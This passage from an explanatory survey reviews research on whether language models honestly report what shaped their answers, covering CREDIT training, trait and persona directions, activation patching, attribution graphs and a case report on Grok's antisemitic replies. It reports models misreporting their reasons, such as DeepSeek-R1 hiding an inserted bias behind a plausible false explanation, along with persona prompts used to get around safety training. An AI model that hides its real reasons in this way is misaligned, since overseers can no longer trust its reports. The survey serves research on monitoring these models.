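| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 mini named the most influential suggestions, but it named the others nearly as often. If a suggestion had a 50% chance of being influential, that chance would rise to only 52% if GPT-5 mini named it, and to about 70% if GPT-5.5 did. An answer of "none" is even less informative from most of these models. If Claude Opus 5.5 answered "none", the chance would fall from 50% to 48%.

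### Training the final statement

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT, which works as follows:

1. The model answers questions that come with a piece of supplied information, and writes its own "RELIED ON" line.
2. The removal test shows whether the information was influential.
3. Software replaces only that line and keeps the model's reasoning and answer. The new line names the information if it was influential, and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise it reads "none".
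4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On 105 new questions with user suggestions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training it named none of the suggestions that had influenced its answers, while afterwards it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of those that had no influence. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

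Telling the untrained model exactly what to report helped much less. Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 when instructed to name only information whose absence would have changed its answer.

A model that repeats a wrong suggestion has almost certainly relied on it, which is easy to see if you know the right answer. It is harder to tell whether a suggestion mattered when the model might have given the same answer anyway. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. Most of its remaining false attributions involved answers it might have given anyway. For example, it answered that Monopoly has 32 houses and claimed it would not have said this without the user's suggestion, but all four reruns also gave 32.

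### Notes in the system prompt

Training helped least when the suggested answer was in the system prompt, in a note such as "Answer key for this session (for grading only): X". Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy went from 0.62 to 0.63, well within the margin of error, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The balanced accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 0.52 to 0.58, but the model still named only 20% of the influential notes.

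Nearly all of the trained Qwen3-8B's errors on these notes were omissions. It failed to mention 72% of the influential notes, compared with 17% of influential user suggestions. Its score of 0.63 implies that it falsely credited only about 2% of the notes that made no difference. An answer from this model that names the system prompt is therefore good evidence that the note had an influence. It would raise a 50% chance of influence to 93%, while an answer of "None" would lower that chance only to 42%.

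Rewording the note did not help. The phrase "for grading only" might discourage a model from mentioning the answer key, so Zhou and colleagues also tried a neutral version, "Context: the answer to the user's question is X". The trained model followed this note almost every time, even when the note was wrong, but mentioned it in only 2% of the cases where it was influential. The original instruction asked about information from the user or documents, which a model could take to exclude the system prompt. Adding the system prompt to that list raised the trained model's score from 0.63 to 0.66, but it still mentioned only about a third of the influential notes.

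Zhou and colleagues leave two explanations open. One is that the model never learned to credit system-prompt notes because its training data contained none. The range of the training data clearly matters, since a version trained only on user suggestions learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing, so its score for crediting tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. But the full training data also lacked question metadata and users' claims of expertise, and Qwen3-8B still got better at crediting both, rising from 0.51 to 0.75 on metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 on claims of expertise.

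The other explanation is that the models already tended not to credit the system prompt. This could come from earlier training to keep system prompts confidential or treat them as background, but that is speculation. Adding system-prompt notes to the training data would help distinguish the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues have not tried this.

Some commercial models did cite the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the answer key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer and in none of the others. But it claimed to rely on the neutral note in 96% of the cases where the note made no difference. GPT-5 never named the answer key in the eight cases where the key influenced its answer, but it named the neutral note in 81% of the cases where the note did. A model's reports of what it relied on can therefore be excellent for one line of a system prompt and useless for another,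 though several of these figures come from few cases.

All these notes supplied the answer to a question, whereas "Refuse refunds without a receipt" is an instruction, and a persona is even less like a supplied answer. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well the shop assistant Pip could identify what led it to refuse a refund.

### Acknowledgement that stays in the trace

A model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning without reporting it to the user. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples in a different way. When a suggestion had been influential, they added a sentence to the model's reasoning acknowledging that it was shaping the answer. Balanced accuracy then reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final statement.

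This could have been a side effect of the training data, which still contained the model's original final lines. For influential suggestions, 59% of those lines were "none", so the model might have learned to write that. To test this, the researchers repeated the training without teaching the model anything about the final line. Of the 52 influential suggestions, the model now acknowledged 77% in its reasoning and named none in its final line.

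A trained model's reasoning can contradict its final statement about what it relied on. After training with CREDIT, Qwen3-8B often drafted its "RELIED ON" line while reasoning, and the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of these responses, up from 2% before training. In one case, a metadata tag wrongly gave Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. The model's draft credited the tag, but its final response answered "Fidel Castro" and listed "none" as what it relied on, so the trace would have served the user better.

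*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between detecting an influence and disclosing it. The researchers inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For instance, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the apparent motive from kindness to taking credit. After ordinary fine-tuning, two models with 8 billion parameters could predict fairly well whether an inserted word had changed their answer, but when asked to explain their answers, they often wrote that the word had no effect.

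Cheah and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that mentioned the inserted word if it had changed the answer and left it out otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached only 0.18 when tested on users' opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer.

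The gains may also not be entirely due to better explanations. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential words only once, using the original model. During training, the model's decisions could come to rely more on those words, which would make its explanations more accurate by changing the decisions they described.

### Asking why after inserting the reason

An investigator can also ask a model for its reasons later in the conversation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using cases where they knew the reason because they had written it into the model's reasoning trace.

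The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, which was Einstein for the scientists. The researchers inserted a first-person sentence into the trace, stating a decision to leave that item out and a reason. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and "I HATE HUMAN". After the model had continued the trace and written its list, they asked it, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

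A judge model counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues tested three open models, with 100 samples for every request and each version of the reason:

| Model | Still listed the item: plausible | Still listed the item: extreme | Disclosed the reason: plausible | Disclosed the reason: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 35% | 5% |
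| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 1% |

Without the insertion, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. Tian and Pearl's lower bound therefore implies that the inserted text caused more than 99% of the omissions, so the right answer to the question was unusually clear in this experiment.

The models usually offered respectable reasons instead, such as covering a range of fields. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 explained that Einstein's main work came early in the century and that the list favoured later pioneers. But the list included Marie Curie, who won her Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, so this reason doesn't fit the answer.

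In the same example, the model wrote in its trace, before giving this explanation, that it couldn't reveal its "irrational bias". The system prompt had told the model that its thinking was private and that users could not see it without permission, so what looks like deliberate deception may partly be the model following that instruction. Training also discourages an assistant from expressing the extreme reason, which may explain why all three models disclosed it much less often than the plausible one.

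Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report as many follow-up questions as there were lists, so they seem to have asked why an item was missing even when it wasn't. If all the disclosures came from lists that omitted the item, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be about 63% for those lists, not 35%. The other rates would change by at most about 5 percentage points.

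Hao and colleagues also moved the extreme reason to other parts of the input, in a single case study with DeepSeek-R1 and a list of American presidents that left out Lincoln. When the text was in the user's message, the model explained that the user had asked it to exclude Lincoln. With the text in the system prompt, the model mentioned the constraint in its trace but gave the user a historian's argument about selection criteria. The explanation may have left out the constraint because the text came directly after the line about private thinking, and in its trace the model treated the text as part of the assistant's private thinking.

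In these examples, the model could still read its earlier trace when it explained itself. In an ordinary chat, the application has often deleted that trace by the next turn, so a model asked "why did you refuse?" has to infer its reasons from the prompt and its own refusal.

### Access or a good guess

Suppose Pip names the receipt rule as the reason for a refusal, and reruns confirm it. Pip could be right just because the rule is in the prompt and obviously relevant. Anyone who read the prompt and the customer's message could make the same guess. People also give reasons by guessing in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. A model's statement adds to what a careful reader could infer only if it draws on information about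 the model that the reader lacks. Researchers call this privileged access.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict whether a user's suggestion had influenced the trained model's answer, with and without the model's own statement about it. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer reached an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement added information. But a classifier that was also told whether the suggestion was correct reached 0.91 without the statement, and adding the statement then raised the score by only 0.03. The researchers claim that the model's self-attributions are accurate, but not that they come from introspection.

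On trivia, a model could predict influence fairly well just by judging whether it already knew the answer. This shortcut doesn't explain the whole result, because asking the untrained Qwen3-8B whether it knew the answer predicted influence less accurately than CREDIT did (0.66 compared with 0.80 on a set of 500 questions). The shortcut also has no direct equivalent for a refusal, where Pip would have to predict what it would have done without the receipt rule.

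The evidence that models can predict themselves is mixed, according to the same survey. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found signs that the models had information an outside observer would lack. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

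In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that models do more than guess when they report what they relied on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character was assigned random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models saw the choices but never the weights, and they couldn't infer the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights that actually guided their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. Training the models on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

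These models reported a stable preference that they had acquired in training and that was not in their prompts. Reporting such a preference is different from reporting whether one line of a prompt changed one decision. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

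A model can also follow a preference reliably and still misreport it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. At one point in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After more training on choices alone, the correlation between its reports and choices rose to 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

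Even accurate reports may not depend on what they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report how active one of their own neurons was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, many reports no longer matched it, particularly for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to infer the value from other signals. Training them on overwritten values as well fixed most of this. CREDIT could have a similar weakness, because its training rewards any method that produces the right final line, including guessing based on which suggestions usually matter.

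Singh and colleagues found that guessing could explain some earlier claims of introspection. In one kind of test, models had predicted labels computed from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well. In another, models had to detect when researchers injected a "thought" into their activity. When Singh and colleagues injected nothing but added prompts such as "You are obsessed with X", models often reported an injected thought. Such a prompt is close to a persona instruction, and the models could not reliably tell its effect from that of an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying its content. If so, a model might detect that something had affected it and still name the wrong line of its prompt as the cause.

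Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to predict whether removing part of an input, such as a hint, would change a target model's answer. In this task and two others, models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them. But this advantage may come from similarity to the target rather than from being the same model, since the older Llama 3 8B described the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did.

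An investigator can make the same comparison for a system prompt by giving a second model the full prompt and the decision, then asking it which line was responsible. If the second model's answers agreed with reruns as often as the first model's did, the first model's explanation of its own decision would be no better than an outsider's reading of the prompt.

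## Measuring the persona's effect inside the model

Reasoning traces and self-attributions are text that the model generates. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also measure the numbers it computes while generating that text. These measurements can show that the persona is represented inside the model. To find out whether the persona affected a decision, researchers have to change those numbers and see whether the decision changes.

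### Activations and trait directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. These lists are the model's activations. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into scores, called logits, which determine the probability of each possible next token.

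One can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many character traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find the direction for carefulness with money, researchers write one system prompt that asks for it and another that asks for the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both, and a judge model may discard answers that don't show the intended trait. The direction is the difference between the two average activations. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*,

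v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

where the first sum runs over D⁺, the answers with the trait, and the second over D⁻, the answers without it. h(x) is the activation at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of answer x.

Projecting any other activation a onto this direction gives a single number:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose the shop assistant Pip's activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 5) in careful answers and (0, 1) in careless ones. Then v, the difference between them, is (3, 4), with length ‖v‖ = 5. If the activation just before Pip refuses a refund is (2, 4), its projection is (2 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 4.4. The careful average projects to 5.8 and the careless one to 0.8, so this activation is closer to the careful average along v.

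An operator could log this number beside every decision, but would have to choose which tokens to measure. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. The last one suits a decision log best because it comes before the model has written anything, while an average over the response partly reflects the words of the response. The log should also record the layer and the version of the direction, since readings from different layers or models are not comparable.

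### What the directions have revealed

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these directions as "persona vectors" in 2025. According to *The Assistant Axis*, they used the vectors to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning.

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies showed each trait. The researchers then steered the models by adding up to 2.5 times the trait's vector to the activations during writing, and scored the replies again. They labelled a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. There were 24 natural traits in Qwen and 29 in gpt-oss, including all nine traits meant for agents, such as curiosity and autonomy. This fits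 the island experiment, where removing a persona that called for curiosity had no visible effect.

A trait that already scores 95 can gain at most five points, so the label doesn't mean that the direction has no effect on behaviour. Subtracting the vector would have been a better test of such traits, but the researchers only added it.

The method also needs examples of the trait. When given a system prompt to be evil, gpt-oss refused to write the answers. This left nothing to contrast, so Zeng and colleagues had to take the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

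*The Assistant Axis* examines whole characters instead of single traits. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They also collected responses from each model's default character, the Assistant. The axis is the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant end, it took on roles more fully. When prompted to act as a debugger, it normally called itself Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

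A model's position on the axis is only moderately useful as a warning of harmful replies. In 2,750 conversations, the researchers gave the model a role and an unrelated question, measured its position, and then asked harmful questions. The position correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A logged position can therefore show that the model had moved away from its default character, but not which character it had moved towards.

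The same researchers also tested the axis by intervention. Whenever a projection onto the axis fell below a threshold τ, they raised it back to τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2 to the projection. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, applying the formula prevented nearly 60% of the harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safety training. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of ability. A low position on the axis therefore contributed to many of these harmful replies.

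A persona prompt doesn't necessarily replace the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-3-4B-IT that it was a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. They analysed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. A feature is a direction that often corresponds to one recognisable concept. Of the features the researchers had selected in a middle layer, the personas shared 44 with the Assistant, whereas characters in stories the model wrote shared only seven. Strengthening certain features in an earlier layer made the Assistant reappear mid-role and comment on how it would play the character. This could be one reason why models in the story experiment usually acted the same way with and without a persona, although the two studies used different models.

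### Represented or used

A model can represent a persona without using it in a decision. Pip's prompt includes the line "You are careful with the shop's money" on every call, so its activations may point towards carefulness even when it is stating the opening hours. A high reading would then show only that the line was in the prompt, which the log already shows.

Even if readings are higher before refusals than before approvals, the direction may not cause the refusals. For example, a customer who sounds dishonest might raise the reading and separately cause the refusal. An intervention avoids this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the activation.

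Suppose Pip refuses 80% of refunds with the persona and 20% without it. Researchers leave the persona in the prompt but lower the reading to the value it usually has without the persona. If refusals fall to 30%, 50 of the 60 percentage points the persona added depend on that direction. If refusals stay at 80%, Pip may not use the direction, or another part of the model may be enough to produce the refusal. The second case is overdetermination, which can occur inside the model as well as in the prompt.

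Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) ran a large test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They adapted a framework from psychology that explains behaviour through the person, the situation and the behaviour itself. To represent the person, they looked for features linked to five broad personality traits. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, with both reactions in a pair set in the same situation, and selected features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. They then strengthened and weakened each feature and checked whether the model's answers changed in line with the trait and stayed coherent.

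Three psychologists checked 723 candidate features that distinguished the reactions and accepted only 138, or 19%. One rejected feature was active in 88.4% of the conscientious reactions and only 9.6% of the opposite ones, but steering it barely changed the model's answer. At every steering strength, the model said it would remain "calm and focused". Anyone who had only measured when this feature was active would probably have concluded that it made the model conscientious.

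The model may use the feature even though steering with it failed. The feature is in layer 23, fairly late in the model, where fewer layers remain to act on the change. Danilov and colleagues left out a late layer of Gemma for this reason, after finding that steering there had little effect.

For the "situation", Zhang and colleagues chose one successful feature per trait and asked the model for advice in new situations. The table gives the share of usable answers that chose the option typical of a high level of the trait. A persona prompt served as a comparison:

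| Trait | No intervention | Feature weakened / strengthened | Persona prompt: low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.62 |

Steering the same features during tests of social skills changed the model's behaviour. Strengthening extraversion, for instance, improved its expressive skills but made it worse at managing details.

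These features can change what the model chooses, but a persona prompt may not work through them. The persona prompt for openness moved the score by 21 points and the feature by only 3, so the prompt probably had most of its effect in some other way. A direct test would be to give the model the persona prompt and then suppress the feature.

Steering can also damage the model's output. When Zhang and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector for neuroticism, the neuroticism score rose to 0.93, but only 14% of the answers were still usable. If a model in that state changes its decision, the change is weak evidence of what a persona would do.

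### Prompted and steered agents

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared persona prompts with two kinds of steering in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one task, forty agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and an even chance of winning a larger or smaller prize. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would start to gamble at a prize of 100. The table shows where the agents actually switched:

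| Intervention | Prize at which agents start to gamble |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Persona prompt, "barely risky" | no change |
| Persona prompt, "slightly risky" | 20 to 25 |
| Two risk features, moderately strengthened | about 75 |
| Two risk features, strengthened further | 65 to 70 |
| Trained direction | targets from about 30 to 200, missed by about 2 on average |

One version of the prompt had no effect on the agents, but changing a single word made them absurdly give up a guaranteed 50 for a gamble that averaged about 10. Steering the features changed their behavior more gradually. The researchers trained the direction, a linear probe, by contrasting runs in which the agent gambled with runs in which it didn't. They then searched for the steering strength that would hit each target, which makes the probe's accuracy less surprising.

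Prompting sometimes worked as well as steering or better. When the agents accepted or rejected a share of someone else's money, worked examples with reasoning raised the lowest share they would accept from roughly 10 to 40. In a test of creative uses for a brick, strengthening three creativity features didn't improve the ratings, but asking the model to reason first did.

The study also shows that an investigator who reads only the top of a list of active features can miss a very large effect. Fan and colleagues ranked the features that were most active during the lottery, and the top three were the same with and without the risk-taking persona, even though the persona moved the switching point from about 125 to 20.

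### The persona in the trace and the one inside

Researchers can also use trait directions to compare a reasoning trace with the activations behind it. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight "reasoning personas", such as planner, explorer and verifier, which are ways of working on a problem rather than characters from a system prompt. Another model labelled each paragraph of a trace with the persona it expressed. The researchers then projected the paragraph's activations onto all eight directions and ranked the personas from most to least active.

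A paragraph scores 1 if its labelled persona ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. Random ranking gives an average of 0.34. As a tougher comparison, the researchers always ranked the personas by how common their labels were:

| Model | Ranked by activations | Ranked by how common the labels are |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
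| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The match was better than chance for all four models, though barely so for Qwen, and the activations beat the simple frequency ranking for only two. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a mismatch may reflect activity inside the model that the text doesn't express, or that the directions may not be specific enough to the personas they are named after. They add that a paragraph can contain both planning and verification, in which case giving it a single label makes the match look worse than it is.

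Some evidence supports the second explanation. The eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent ones, depending on the model. They were also about as good as random directions at predicting whether an answer was correct. A mismatch between a trace and a persona reading is therefore weak evidence of a hidden persona.

Steering towards the personas that predicted correct answers, and away from those that predicted wrong ones, raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in three of the models. But accuracy fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning, which had the best match between text and activations.

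### Activation patching

Projection onto a trait direction doesn't show how an instruction reaches the output. Activation patching can locate the parts of the model that carry its effect. It uses two prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different answers:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record the answer.
3. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace the output of one component with the saved version from the first run.
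4. Measure how far the answer moves towards that of the first run.

If replacing one component restores the first answer, that component carries information that makes the difference.

The most direct test on system prompt text comes from Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. Their system prompts gave three small models an identity such as "good student" or "bad student", so that one word distinguished each pair of prompts. The models then answered multiple-choice questions. For the patching, the researchers used questions that a model answered correctly with one identity and incorrectly with the other. They measured

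Δ = (change in the correct answer's logit) − (average change across all four answers)

In the main model, Llama 3.2 1B, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11. Replacing the layer 1 MLP's output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as replacing it at every token. The early layers apparently turn the word into a richer representation, which the middle layers then use to select the answer.

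This traces one word of a system prompt to an output token, but the decisions were unusually sensitive to that word. Across all the questions, negative identities lowered the correct answer's probability by only 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones. A real persona file is also harder to patch, because the method works best when two prompts line up token by token, and several paragraphs about someone's values have no obvious counterpart of equal length.

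In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) show that internal measurements can also track individual cases. They asked five models for film recommendations after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, and after matching conversations without the hints. They used patching to find the layers that mattered and measured how much the activations there differed between the two versions. For hints that the user was Black, the size of this difference correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the increase in stereotyped recommendations. Removing the corresponding direction reduced the hints' influence on some models, often by more than telling the model to ignore demographics did.

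Yan and colleagues also found that adding up internal effects can overstate the influence on a model's recommendations. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, the changes in activations largely added up, but the recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the shifts from each hint alone. The hints were in the conversation, so these results may not carry over to system prompts.

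### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the route from the input to one output token. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to build one:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate them using a small number of active features.
2. Run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at the values they take on it. Each feature's input and each output logit are now simple sums of contributions.
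3. Compute how much each input token and feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw these contributions as weighted arrows.
4. Remove the weakest arrows and work out what the remaining features represent.

For Pip's refusal, the graph might have arrows from "Refuse refunds without a receipt" to a feature for missing proof of purchase, and from that feature to the first word of the refusal.

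People used to label and group the features by hand, which took a long time. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do it. The model was tested on 100 prompts with questions about capitals, each requiring an intermediate step, and it found the features for that step in 97 of them.

Transcoders imitate the model imperfectly. The graph collects whatever they fail to reproduce in separate error nodes, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains for an image model. There is no single figure for how much of the computation this leaves unexplained, because it depends on the transcoders and the prompt. A graph of one decision should therefore come with its own figure, for example

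unexplained share = total size of the error contributions / total size of all contributions

*ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so it doesn't have this kind of error.

Frozen attention is a bigger problem for studying personas. A graph can show what information attention brought to the output, but not why the model attended to those tokens. Poonia and Jain found that some attention heads (the separate units within an attention part) attended more to racial identities in the system prompt, and that this attention fell when the researchers patched in early activations from another identity. A persona that works by directing attention this way could have a large effect that the graph only partly shows.

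Each graph also covers only one token. If Pip reasons before it refuses, the graph for the refusal may lead back mostly to the reasoning trace, and the investigator would need more graphs to explain the trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) limits the work by tracing only selected reasoning tokens.

An attribution graph still needs to be tested by intervention, because it describes a simplified copy of the model. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) removed the features and paths that their graphs had identified in OLMo-2 7B, which changed the output's probability much more than removing random ones did. Their prompts, such as "The capital of France is", were simpler than Pip's 6,212-token prompt. These studies have traced facts and one-word identities, but not an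 ordinary system-prompt rule like the one about receipts.

### Who can use these methods

All these methods need access to the model's activations, and steering and patching also require control over the software that runs it. Anyone with enough computing power can use them on an open-weight model. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full test takes around 10 hours on a graphics processor per trait. Once the direction has been found, computing a projection for each decision takes almost no time.

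For a hosted model, the provider could log such readings or run an intervention after an incident, but its customers can't. They could send the same prompt to an open model and measure that, but the result would describe how the open model uses the persona, and the hosted model may have different defaults. The evidence so far also comes from fairly small or older models. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, covers no frontier models and no models in a reasoning mode, so its results may not hold for the systems people are most likely to investigate.

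## Case reports from deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the prompt and could rerun it. When a commercial product misbehaves, investigators depend on whatever logs exist, and often only the company that runs the model can test anything. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have left enough of a public record to show how claims about a prompt hold up in these conditions.

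### Grok's offensive replies

Users of the social network X can call Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, into a thread by writing "@grok". On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt, and they stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

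The website *groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, which lists eleven added instructions. According to xAI, "multiple ablations and experiments" showed that three of them were responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

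Removing lines and rerunning the model is the right way to support such a claim, but the statement gives no rates. It would be true whether deleting the three lines cut offensive replies from 60% to 1% or from 6% to 4%. xAI also didn't report whether it removed the lines separately or together, which matters because two of them push the model in the same direction. The other eight instructions included "You are maximally based and truth seeking AI" and a line against deferring to mainstream authority. These look just as suspicious, and xAI didn't report what happened when it removed them.

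Grok was inconsistent that day, so single replies are a poor guide to how it behaved. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video with a detailed timeline, describes how Grok praised Hitler when users baited it and then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up.

The best evidence in the statement is a test xAI ran after deleting all eleven lines. The company simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. This comparison keeps the inputs fixed, but xAI had also rebuilt other parts of the system by then, so the instructions may not have been the only thing that changed.

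The timing also supports xAI's account, since Grok had answered similar political questions neutrally the day before. But several other things may have changed that week. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read relays a suggestion that xAI had already connected the bot to its new model, Grok 4. He adds that editing a prompt usually isn't enough to change a bot's personality so completely, and he suspects that training data contributed. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that Grok entered a feedback loop by searching X for trends and finding its own viral replies.

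xAI's answer to the first suggestion was that the cause was independent of the underlying model. That may be correct about where the code change happened, but an instruction's influence always depends on the model that receives it. The same eleven lines might have produced nothing worse than bad jokes from a model with different training. According to 80,000 Hours, Musk himself later gave up on fixing the problem with a better system prompt, after several hours of trying.

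Outsiders couldn't have found the three lines by reading xAI's published prompts. Two days after the incident, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had recently added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which seemed the obvious cause. xAI blamed a line about offending people, but Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line didn't appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. The statement isn't a reliable source for the exact text either, because in the reproduced version that line begins "You tell like it is" in the list of eleven and "You tell it like it is" in the list of three.

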